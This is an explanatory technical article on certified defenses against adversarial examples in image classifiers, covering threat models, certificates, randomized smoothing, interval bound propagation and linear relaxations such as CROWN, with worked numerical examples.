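# Certified robustness: why provable defenses against adversarial examples stayed too weak to deploy

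## What is a certified defense?

A certified defense is a method of training or running a machine-learning model that yields mathematical proofs about the model's answers. Each proof covers one input and guarantees that no change of a stated kind, up to a stated size, can alter the answer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe such defenses as "provably robust against all attackers in some family". Researchers have built them since 2017, mostly for image classifiers. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, observed that certified defenses see little adoption and that companies still deploy models that are easy to fool.

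### Scores and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each color, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The model computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The gap between the highest score and the runner-up is the margin. If "panda" scores 5.0 and the runner-up, "gibbon", scores 4.2, the model answers "panda" with a margin of 0.8. To change the answer, an attacker has to push that margin below zero.

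An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labeled "panda". For each number in the image, they worked out which direction would raise the network's error, then moved the number 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the changed picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the two pictures.

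Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have an average magnitude of m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction increases the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, it rises by 10.5, though no single pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. This is why a classifier can correctly classify grainy photographs and still fail on a much fainter deliberate change.

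### Measuring the change

The change to the input is called the perturbation, written δ. Researchers commonly measure its size with the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one value.

If an attacker changes a three-pixel image with brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the perturbation is δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. If the attacker instead brightens all three pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.07. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by the full allowance at once, whereas under an ℓ2 limit, changing more pixels means changing each of them less. The two norms can differ greatly on a real image. For example, changing each of 150,000 numbers by 0.007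 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007 and an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7. A radius is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified.

The norm and the size limit are part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes the standard assumption about knowledge as "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. The field is much stricter about what the attacker may change, because an "imperceptible" change is hard to define formally. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) acknowledges this difficulty and describes a limit on the norm as a common substitute for a formal definition.

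### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer at one input stays the same for every perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius. Proving this requires showing that the smallest margin an attacker could reach within that radius is above zero.

For a linear classifier the proof takes two lines. A model might choose between two classes by the sign of the margin 2a − b + 2c − 2.1, where a, b and c are the brightnesses of three pixels. At (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) the margin is 0.3. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker does the most damage by lowering a and c by ε and raising b by ε, which reduces the margin by 5ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.06, so no smaller perturbation can change the answer, and the certified radius is 0.06. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst attack moves directly against the weight vector (2, −1, 2), which has length 3, so the margin falls by 3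 per unit of distance and the certified radius is 0.10. The calculation covers every image inside the limit, so there is no need to try any attacks.

This shortcut doesn't work for a deep network because its slope changes from place to place. Exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the worst-case running time grows extremely fast with network size. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that exact solvers could need several hours for a single input on a network of a few hundred hidden units. Most certified defenses therefore compute a lower bound on the worst margin, which is easier. If that bound is above zero, the prediction is certified.

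Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A model that confidently calls a panda a gibbon can have a valid certificate for "gibbon".

### Soundness and completeness

A certification method is sound if it never issues a certificate for an input where an attack within the limit would succeed. It is complete if every robust input gets a certificate. Soundness is the purpose of certification, and the methods in this field provide it, some with certainty and others, such as randomized smoothing, with a stated probability, typically 99.9%. They usually give up completeness to run faster.

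Locus Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, published a small example that shows the loss. The group trained a network with 100 hidden units to separate twelve points on a plane into two classes, drew a square around each point to mark what an ℓ∞ attacker could reach, and ran a certification method on all twelve. Eight received certificates. For three of the other four, the border between the classes cut through the square, so an attack would have worked and no proof was possible. The plot shows the last point's square entirely on the correct side of the border, so that point was safe, but the method still failed to certify it.

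An incomplete method can fail to certify an input that no allowed perturbation would cause the model to misclassify, because it computes only a lower limit on the model's robustness. To make the calculation tractable, it replaces the set of outputs an attacker could produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. The larger set may include outputs on the wrong side of the decision boundary, although no perturbed input leads to them. A missing certificate can therefore mean that the model is fragile at that input or only that the proof is loose, and an incomplete method gives no way to tell which.

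A model can be robust without being certifiable. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this in a network they had trained on attacked inputs. It withstood a strong attack well, yet their upper bound on its error was far higher than the error the attack caused. Brau and colleagues also point out that a model can be easy to certify without being very robust. A linear classifier, for example, is trivial to certify, but its certified radii will be tiny if its margins are thin.

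### Clean, certified and empirical robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when testers run the best known attacks within the same radius.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Attacks within a given radius change its answer on 30 of those 90, and a sound proof method certifies 45 of the other 60. Clean accuracy is then 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 60%, and certified accuracy is 45%. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every possible attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has thought of. It is at least 45%, because those images are certified, and at most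 60%, because the model is already known to get the other 40 wrong, with or without an attack. The remaining 15 images are undecided because either the attacks were too weak or the proofs were too loose.

Empirical robust accuracy depends on when the model was tested and which attacks the testers ran, as Mangal and colleagues note. It can only fall as attacks improve, whereas the same model's certified accuracy can only rise as people find tighter proofs.

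### Why researchers wanted proofs

By 2017, robustness measured against existing attacks had often failed to hold up against new ones. Defensive distillation, a prominent defense that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Carlini and Wagner introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Other defenses were also broken. Wong and Kolter (2017) remarked in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that many defenses submitted to a leading conference were broken before review was finished.

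Adversarial training, the most durable of the uncertified defenses, trains a model on attacked inputs. The attack may not find the most damaging perturbation, so the loss that training reduces may be well below the true worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out that training can reduce this loss just as well by making the attack fail as by making the model robust. For instance, the loss surface can bend so sharply around each training image that the slope at the image misleads the attack. A stronger attack then finds what the weaker one missed. Certified training avoids this problem by reducing an upper limit on the worst-case loss, because the true loss can never exceed that limit.

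A proof also holds against attacks that haven't been invented yet, because it covers every δ within the limit, however an attacker finds it. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) added that the same guarantee covers sensor noise and hardware faults of that size, and called such guarantees "absolutely necessary" for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside the threat model.

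### The first certified defenses

Exact solvers had already produced proofs for very small networks when Hein and Andriushchenko posted their theorem in May 2017. The theorem gives any classifier with smooth scores a radius at each input, equal to the margin divided by the steepest rate at which the margin can shrink nearby. In the three-pixel example, that is 0.3 divided by 3. Since a network's slope varies, they took the steepest value within a distance R of the input, capped the guarantee at R, and chose the R that gave the best result. They worked out the bound for ℓ2 perturbations in networks with one hidden layer and in kernel methods, an older technique that compares an input with stored training examples. They also added a training penalty that flattens the margin's slope at the training points, as a proxy for optimizing the guarantee itself.

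Two groups working independently began training networks on the guarantee at nearly the same time. Raghunathan and colleagues, in a paper from January 2018, studied networks with one hidden layer under an ℓ∞ limit. They let the slope of each hidden unit take any value between 0 and 1, even values that no allowed image could produce, and relaxed the resulting problem into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve. The bound was too loose to be useful on ordinary networks, but it became informative when they trained a network to make it small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the trained network's error above 35%. The strongest attack they reported caused an error of 16%.

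Wong and Kolter's method, posted in November 2017 and published in 2018, could handle deeper networks. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Wherever a unit's input might have either sign, the method allows any output within a triangle that encloses the function's graph. Finding the worst case over all these triangles is a linear program, and they bounded its solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, which was fast enough to repeat during training. On the same digits and with the same limit of 0.1, they proved that no attack could cause more than 5.82% error. Their own attacks caused 4.11% error, so the true worst case for that network lay between the two figures. Their method can also screen inputs as they arrive, flagging every adversarial example within the limit along with some harmless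 inputs.

Most later work belongs to one of three families. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it and derives the radius from how lopsided the vote is. Bound propagation calculates limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer, until it has limits on the final scores. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is its simplest form, and Wong and Kolter's method is an early example. Lipschitz-limited networks, which follow the logic of Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, have layers that cap how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input, so the margin converts directly into a radius.

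## How does randomized smoothing guarantee a prediction?

Randomized smoothing gets its certificates from a majority vote over noisy copies of an input x, without analyzing the network's layers. The network that classifies each copy is called the base classifier, f. The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, g.

Formally, g(x) is the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η is Gaussian noise. The noise shifts each number in the image by a separate random draw from a bell curve centered on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise, and about two-thirds of the shifts are smaller than σ. Noise with σ = 0.5 covers a photograph in heavy static.

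An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of possible noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so many noisy copies of x could also be noisy copies of x + δ. This overlap limits how much the vote shares can differ between the two inputs, however erratic the network is.

### The first proof, from differential privacy

Several groups had used noisy voting as a defense without proving anything about it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof. Differential privacy is a way to publish results from a database without exposing any one person's record. It requires enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. For two databases that differ in one record, and any set of results S, the condition is P(first result in S) ≤ e^β × P(second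 result in S) + γ, where β and γ are small numbers that set how strong the protection is.

Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, scales the noise to the size of attack it should withstand, and averages the network's scores over many runs. They proved that no attack of that size can push a class's average score s below (s − γ)/e^β or above e^β × s + γ.

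If β = 0.5 and γ = 0, e^β is about 1.65. If "panda" averages 0.70 and "gibbon" 0.20, an attack can lower "panda" to no less than 0.42 and raise "gibbon" to no more than 0.33, so the prediction is certified. If "gibbon" averages 0.28 instead, its upper limit is 0.46, which is above 0.42, so PixelDP issues no certificate.

Differential privacy also holds after any further computation on the noisy data, so the proof does not depend on the layers after the noise. This let PixelDP certify predictions of Inception, a large Google network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. PixelDP's bound was loose, but a second group tightened it later in 2018 with tools from information theory, and in 2019 a third group found the best possible bound.

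### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, considered a base classifier that answers A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and answers each other class on at most a share pB. They proved that g answers A at every x + δ for which the ℓ2 norm of δ is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, giving the t that matches a probability, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If one rival gets all the votes that A does not, then pB = 1 − pA and the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

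With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. PixelDP's bound gives about 0.20 for the same noise and votes.

The theorem holds for any classifier f, whatever its size or architecture, even if its outputs are random. The radius grows with the noise level and with the top class's lead over the runner-up. It approaches infinity only as pA approaches 1, because Gaussian noise can produce any possible image, so pA = 1 would mean that f returns A for almost every image.

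### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B, and a fixed perturbation δ. It assumes only that f returns A on a share pA of the cloud around x. The goal is to show that f must return A on more than half of the cloud around x + δ. Since f could be any classifier with that share, Cohen and colleagues looked for the one that returns A on the smallest share of the cloud around x + δ.

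Suppose an adversary designs f. The adversary must assign A enough points to cover a share pA of the old cloud, but wants those points to cover as little of the new cloud as possible. The adversary therefore ranks all points by the ratio of new density to old density and assigns A those with the lowest ratios until they cover pA of the old cloud. Any other choice would include some higher-ratio points, and swapping them for lower-ratio points that cover the same share of the old cloud would reduce A's share of the new cloud. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistical testing.

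For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The lowest-ratio points therefore fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For the half-space to contain a share pA of the old cloud, the boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from x.

The rest is a one-dimensional calculation. Moving the center of the cloud toward the boundary by the length of δ reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of δ. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. A perturbation of length 0.3 cuts A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, one of length 0.5 to 61%, and one of length 0.7 to 45%, which is low enough for A to lose. In this worst case, A keeps its majority exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

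With more than two classes, the same argument also limits the runner-up's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two limits equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-space construction gives a classifier that has the same vote shares at x but whose smoothed answer changes. The radius is exact for a linear classifier, so smoothing the three-pixel classifier from the previous section with any σ gives its true ℓ2 radius of 0.10. For other classifiers, the formula can greatly underestimate the radius. Cohen and colleagues constructed one whose smoothed answer is the same at every input, but the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one of those inputs.

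*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius by treating smoothing as a limit on slope. If p(x) is the vote share of a class, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The gap between the winner and the runner-up on that scale can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, so dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem also divides a margin by a maximum slope, but that slope depends on the network and is hard to calculate, whereas here the noise determines it.

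### Predicting and certifying

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so randomized smoothing estimates it from a finite sample of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues wrote one procedure for predicting a class and another for certifying the prediction.

The prediction procedure runs the classifier on n noisy copies of the input, often as few as 100, and compares the two classes with the most votes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that lopsided. If "panda" beats "gibbon" by 80 votes to 15, the procedure answers "panda", but if the count is 55 to 40, it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the one most likely under the noise is at most α, which users usually set to 0.001. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

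The certification procedure has four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate, A.
2. Run a fresh set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower confidence limit on pA, a value that the true share exceeds with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return A with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

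The procedure uses fresh copies because the class that comes first in a small sample has often won partly by luck, so reusing those votes would overstate its share. The procedure also assumes that all votes not cast for A went to one rival. This can only make the radius smaller, and Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single class.

If σ = 0.5 and A wins 90,300 of 100,000 votes, the lower limit is about 0.90 and the radius about 0.64. If A wins 903 of 1,000 votes, the share is the same but the limit falls to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.56.

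The 0.1% failure probability comes from the random draws of noise, not from the attacker's choice of perturbation. For any given input, at most one run in 1,000 returns a radius that is too large, so a test on 10,000 images could include about ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues worked out a correction for this and found that it barely changed certified accuracy.

An attacker can still exploit the finite sample. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave A with just over half of the votes in an infinitely large sample. The certificate remains true because A still wins that vote, but a small sample looks like a tie, so the prediction procedure abstains.

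The formula also requires vote shares counted over all the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies before voting. If 90% of the remaining copies vote for A, using 0.9 in the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64, but the answer can change inside that radius because only 9% of all the copies voted for A. Using shares of the full set, 9% for A and 1% for its rival, gives a valid radius of about 0.25.

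### How the number of votes caps the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that pA is 1. If all n copies vote for A, the lower limit on pA is α^(1/n), so the largest radius the procedure can return is σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At 99.9% confidence, that radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

The cap on the certified radius rises very slowly with the number of samples. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Even the usual 100,000 samples per image take over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images, according to *RRISE* (2026), so in practice a larger radius requires a larger σ.

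### The noise dilemma

For a given vote share, the certified radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also obscures the image, so the network recognizes it in fewer noisy copies. Suppose a network recognizes a panda in 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 65% at σ = 1. The certified radii are then 0.58, 0.64 and 0.39. The middle setting gives the largest radius for this picture, but a blurrier picture might do better with less noise and a very clear one with more.

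A standard smoothed classifier uses one σ for every input. The table shows the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes. The radius 0 column shows clean accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
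| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap. At σ = 0.12, for example, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.46. Raising σ to 1.00 makes a radius of 1.5 possible for 14% of images but lowers clean accuracy from 83% to 47%.

Higher-resolution images ease the problem somewhat, because averaging neighboring pixels cancels part of the noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise, and so twice the radius, with no loss of accuracy.

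### Making the base classifier cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it certifies very little for one that fails on noisy images, as ordinary classifiers do. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 numbers, so noise at σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of around 190, which puts a noisy copy very far from any picture the network saw in training. When Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing directly to a standard ImageNet classifier in *Denoised Smoothing*, they could certify only 4% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

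The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training images, with the same σ as in the vote. Lecuyer and colleagues had already found that PixelDP had almost no certified accuracy when trained without noise. Cohen and colleagues justified training with noise by arguing that lowering the usual training loss on noisy images approximately raises a lower limit on the logarithm of the correct class's vote share. They also found that certified accuracy dropped when the training noise didn't match the σ of the vote, and that too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

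A stronger remedy is to train on attacks against the vote. Cohen and colleagues tried maximizing the network's average loss over the noisy copies, but this worked poorly because of the logarithm in the loss. If the correct class has a probability of 0.01 on one noisy copy, lowering it to 0.0001 adds a lot to the average loss but hardly changes the average probability. Salman, Yang and colleagues got better results by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which concentrated the attack on the copies that could still change the outcome.

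For each training image, they estimated the direction of attack from one to eight noisy copies, moved the image a few steps in that direction, and trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the result. The certificate still comes from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and the training only improves the votes that go into it. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier alone gave noticeably weaker certificates, because it trains the network on attacked images without noise.

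Both remedies require retraining the classifier. Denoised smoothing avoids this by passing each noisy copy through a second network, a denoiser, before giving it to an existing classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier combined. Earlier defenses used denoisers to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added.

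Salman, Sun and colleagues first trained denoisers to reproduce the clean image. They got better results when they also trained the denoisers to preserve the classifier's original answer. When the classifier's internals were hidden, as with a commercial service, they trained the denoiser against similar public classifiers. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4% to 33% with full access to the classifier and to 31% without it. They also applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

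Later work replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that running the model in many steps accumulates errors, so the cleaned-up image drifts from the original. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, ran the model only once per noisy copy, which was faster and more accurate. Some preparation for noise is still necessary, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the need for a noise-aware base model among smoothing's main limitations.

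### Noise that depends on the input

No single σ suits every image, so researchers have tried varying it. Varying it from pixel to pixel is straightforward. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that the usual certificates carry over, but the guaranteed radius scales with the smallest noise level in the image, because an attacker could put the whole perturbation into the least noisy pixels.

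Varying σ from image to image is harder because the proof compares two clouds of equal spread. If σ depends on the input, the attacker's perturbation can change it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that earlier methods that varied σ had ignored this problem and that their certificates were unjustified. It also proved that in high dimensions σ may change only very slowly between neighboring inputs. In 150,000 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise falls in a shell about 387σ from the center and only about σ thick. Changing σ by 1% moves the shell by almost 4σ, so the two clouds barely overlap, and a worst-case classifier could give a different answer on each.

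Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, got around this by requiring σ to be constant only near the input x. If σ takes the same value everywhere within a distance Rσ of x, the slope argument works there as it does for a fixed σ. The final radius is the smaller of Rσ and the ordinary certified radius. They also checked their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

One method uses smoothing a second time to establish that the noise level σ is locally constant. A smoothed classifier with its own fixed noise selects σ for each image from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The usual certification procedure then gives a radius within which this choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ and gets its own radius. The final certificate uses the smaller radius, so if the first is 0.9 and the second is 1.3, the certificate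 is for 0.9. Each stage may fail with a probability of at most 0.05%, which keeps the total within the usual 0.1%.

Certifying an image this way took about 60% longer than standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the two-stage system certified 45% of images, compared with 39% for the best earlier input-dependent method. A standard smoothed classifier with σ fixed at 0.25 certified 57% at that radius but none at 1.0 or beyond, where the two-stage system certified some. Letting σ vary therefore allows one model to certify images at both small and large radii, but a classifier with σ chosen for a small radius can still certify more images at that radius.

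## How do bound propagation and Lipschitz limits guarantee a prediction?

Bound propagation and Lipschitz limits certify a prediction using the network's weights rather than a vote over noisy copies of the input, so their certificates have no failure probability.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP replaces every number in the network with a range. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each pixel's range runs from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store a range as a center and a radius when it enters a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. The two rules are

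new center = W × old center + b,
new radius = |W| × old radius,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because an attacker can move each input in whichever direction pushes the output the same way. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so its output range runs from the ReLU of the lower limit to the ReLU of the upper limit.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. A hidden neuron h₁ computes 2a − b, so its center is 0.8, its radius is (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, and its range is 0.5 to 1.1. A second neuron, h₂, computes b − a + 0.1. Its range is −0.3 to 0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0 to 0.1. If the "panda" score is h₁ + h₂ and the "gibbon" score is 0.5h₁ + 2h₂, "panda" lies between 0.5 and 1.2 and "gibbon" between 0.25 and 0.75. The ranges overlap, so comparing them gives no certificate.

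The overlap is false because "panda" is lowest when h₁ is 0.5 and "gibbon" is highest when h₁ is 1.1, and h₁ can't have both values at once. Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss of precision by bounding the difference between the scores directly. Here "panda" minus "gibbon" is 0.5h₁ − h₂, which is at least 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so the prediction is certified. The bound is exact in this case, since an attacker can reduce the margin to 0.15 by setting both pixels to 0.5. With more classes, the lower bound on this difference must be above zero for every rival class.

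The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small digit-recognition network, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds for one pass through the training images, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. Mirman and colleagues had trained networks with this kind of arithmetic earlier in 2018. They called it differentiable abstract interpretation, after a 1970s technique for proving facts about programs. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended their system to networks with 34 and 100 layers.

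### Where intervals lose precision

IBP computes a range for each neuron but doesn't track which inputs produce each value. Suppose a network has one input x between −ε and ε, two hidden neurons, and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output equals the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron the range 0 to ε and adds the ranges to get 0 to 2ε, but an output of 2ε would require x to be ε and −ε at the same time.

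The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) get looser with depth. Suppose a layer turns the pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying it twice returns the original pair, so 20 such layers leave the input unchanged. IBP multiplies the interval's radius by √2 at every layer, so after 20 layers its range is 1,024 times too wide. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* that interval bounds on deep networks often become too wide to be useful.

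### Training on the bound

Because IBP takes little compute, Gowal and colleagues could run it at every training step and train the network to make its own bounds tight. For each training image, IBP computes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Certified training minimizes the usual loss calculated on these scores, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This loss can be high because the network is fragile or because the IBP bounds are loose, and training reduces both problems.

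This fails if training starts at the full ε. The initial weights are random, and the ranges in the later layers are so wide that the pessimistic scores put the wrong classes far ahead on every image. Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0, where the ranges have no width and the loss is the ordinary one, and raise ε slowly so that the weights can adapt while the ranges are still narrow. Their results were worse without this schedule. They also mix in the ordinary loss on clean images, with a weight that starts at 1 and ends at 0.5, and often train at a larger ε than they test at.

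In a toy network with two inputs and three hidden layers, the box that IBP computed around the possible outputs was far too big at first and shrank toward the true set during training. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the trained network's error, and a solver that needed far more computation lowered that bound only to 8.05%.

The original recipe took hundreds of passes through the training data to raise ε, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Later researchers reduced the number of passes with better initial weights and normalization layers. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter method, described below, for the final scores. CROWN-IBP shifts back toward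 intervals alone as ε grows.

Newer methods train on a mix of the interval bound propagation (IBP) bound and the loss under attack. The loss under attack is a lower limit on the true worst-case loss, and the IBP bound is an upper limit. For example, if a network's true worst-case loss on an image is 1.2, an attack might reach 0.8 and IBP might give 3.0. A network trained only on attacks is hard to certify, while training only on IBP heavily penalizes the network for errors that no attacker could cause.

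MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the two losses. With a weight of 0.1 on the bound, the loss in the example is 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02. SABR runs an attack to find a damaging point inside the allowed region, draws a small box around that point, and applies IBP to the box. The smaller box keeps the ranges narrower, but the worst perturbation may lie outside it.

Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training alone proves nothing about robustness. The certificates come from a separate verifier that checks the whole perturbation region after training, and they are as sound as any others. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best methods of this kind still rely on interval bounds even though tighter bounds exist.

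### Linear relaxations

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers, so it keeps track of dependencies between neurons that interval bounds ignore. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN.

CROWN first needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input y of every ReLU. If l is above zero, the ReLU passes y on unchanged, and if u is below zero, it outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If the range straddles zero, the graph of the ReLU has a bend, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

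- The upper line joins the two ends of the graph and has the formula u/(u − l) × (y − l).
- The lower line is s × y, where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN uses 1 if u is at least as far from zero as l, and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the graph as small as possible.

For a range from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75 × (y + 1) and the lower line is y.

CROWN then works backward from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron with a line. To get a lower limit on the margin, it uses the lower line for neurons with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights. This gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer down. Repeating the step back to the pixels produces a linear function that never exceeds the true margin. As with the three-pixel classifier, an ℓ∞ perturbation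 of size ε can lower this function by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights.

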